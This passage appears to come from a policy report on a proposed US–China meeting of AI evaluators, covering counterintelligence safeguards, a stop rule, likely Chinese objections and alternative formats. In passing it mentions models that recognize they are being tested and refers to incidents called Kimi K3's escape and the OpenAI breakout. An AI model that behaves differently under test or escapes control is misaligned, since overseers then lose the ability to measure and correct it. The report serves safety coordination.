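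| 14 days before | Counterintelligence officers brief the team and rehearse difficult questions with them. |
| 2 days before | Technicians issue the devices. |
| Within 3 days after | One office debriefs each American separately, and technicians inspect the devices. |
| 14 days after | The three delegations publish a joint technical summary. |
| 30 days after | The official decides whether to hold a second meeting. |

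The six questions would cover who tests a model, when they test it, how often they repeat each test, who sees the results, what result would delay a release, and how testers deal with models that recognize a test. The Americans could answer mostly from published policies. If the Chinese answers were uninformative, CAISI could stop after 45 days, having revealed almost nothing.

The rehearsal should give each evaluator a planted fact to protect. An evaluator who reveals it should rehearse again, and one who reveals it a second time should not attend the meeting.

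**Stop rule.** Any participant could pause the discussion without giving a reason. The American leader would have to end the meeting if:

- someone who was not on the agreed list took part
- anyone tampered with an American device or tried to gain access to one
- a guest raised the same closed topic again after two refusals and a warning from the chair
- an American revealed information that a company or agency had asked the team to protect

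The leader would respond to smaller slips by pausing and making a note for the debriefing, so that participants had less reason to hide them. The chair's warning matters because a delegate might repeat a question because of poor translation or simple enthusiasm.

CAISI would hold a second meeting only if the attendance matched the list, all five Americans had completed their debriefings, the participants had reported any later contact from the delegates, and nothing had triggered the stop rule. The accountable official would also have to name at least one useful thing that CAISI had learned and could not have found in published work or its own tests. Thirty days is too short to rule out cultivation, so officers would interview the team again after six and twelve months, whether or not the meetings continued.

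A second meeting could cover slightly more, such as a test that a neutral body runs on both sides' private questions. The second meeting should not happen simply because the first was friendly.

### What the Chinese side would demand or refuse

China would have security objections of its own. Lim and Kok reported that it rejects the distillation accusation as "groundless" and opposes measures that would limit its ability to catch up in AI. Chinese officials would therefore probably refuse an agenda that mentioned distillation, or a joint statement that implied guilt. They might ask for relief from American chip controls in return for cooperation, but CAISI has no power to offer that relief. George Chen, an adviser at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's zero-sum attitude as the main problem.

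The Chinese delegates would also have reason to suspect an intelligence operation. CAISI's job includes finding weaknesses in "adversary" AI, and Chu has publicly described dialogue as a way to do the same. The delegates might ask CAISI to send them its findings about Chinese models before publication, as security researchers often do with software makers. That would be reasonable for dangerous flaws that the developer can still fix. But CAISI should refuse to let them delay or edit its general results, since its value to Washington depends on its independence.

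Chinese law could limit what the delegates say. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are not state secrets. A Chinese evaluator who described an unpublished test could therefore face more serious consequences than an American who did the same. Travel may also be a problem, and a meeting in Singapore would be easier for the Chinese side to accept than one in Maryland. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

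Vetting would probably cause another dispute. Beijing might refuse to let its delegates answer questions about relatives or military service, or it might demand the same answers from the Americans, some of whom could hold security clearances. The package requires only names, employers and CVs, which both sides can supply. This gives US agencies less to search, but the topic limits are designed on the assumption that vetting will miss someone.

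China might insist on including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to show that it doesn't accept the academy's place on the US Entity List. CAISI could agree under this package, because published material needs no licence. Members of Congress might still object to the symbolism.

China would probably want equal numbers, official status and a return meeting on its own territory. The first two are easy to grant. A meeting in China would expose the Americans to greater surveillance risks, so CAISI should not promise one in advance. It could offer to keep meeting in third countries, with Chinese and American scientists taking turns setting the agenda.

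Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system for AI incidents would not depend on mutual trust, only on both countries accepting that they share vulnerabilities. A meeting limited to published methods could work on the same basis.

### Alternatives to an official meeting

If the two governments could not agree on such a package, they could choose a format with fewer obstacles.

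| Format | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of non-government experts | Participants need not know government or company secrets | Security agencies have less control over preparation and reporting |
| Larger multinational meeting | No single partner can easily steer the work | More people to vet, and less time for detailed discussion |
| Written exchange | Reviewers can check every word before it leaves | No immediate follow-up questions |

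Non-government experts already have experience of this. R. David Edelman took part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva*. Such meetings can continue when official relations are bad. But participants might get no briefing on elicitation beforehand and no debriefing afterwards, and they cannot commit their governments to anything. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, stressed at the October event that official dialogue matters because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve. Without that approval, a Chinese scientist takes a personal risk by speaking frankly.

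A multinational meeting could build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose joint tests Singapore helped lead. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluations. Chinese evaluators could comment on that list without joining the network or seeing its private tests. But members might not want a Chinese delegation at their regular meetings, because that is where they discuss the results of tests on one another's models.

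Written exchange is the safest choice. It avoids hotel stays and dinners, removes most opportunities for elicitation, and gives reviewers time to consider what several answers reveal together. Chan recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including those already public. For example, each side could write five pages on what it learned from published accounts of Kimi K3's escape and the OpenAI breakout.

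The drawback of written exchange is that government bodies tend to answer cautiously. If a Chinese institute says it "conducts rigorous testing before release", an American evaluator in the same room can ask how many people do the testing and how long they get. By letter, the answer may take a month and be another prepared sentence. Written exchange also makes it hard to find out why two teams' test results differ, since the cause is often a small setting that neither team thought to mention.

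CAISI could send the six questions now, before anyone has agreed to travel, and ask for a meeting only if the replies raised something the two sides could not settle in writing.
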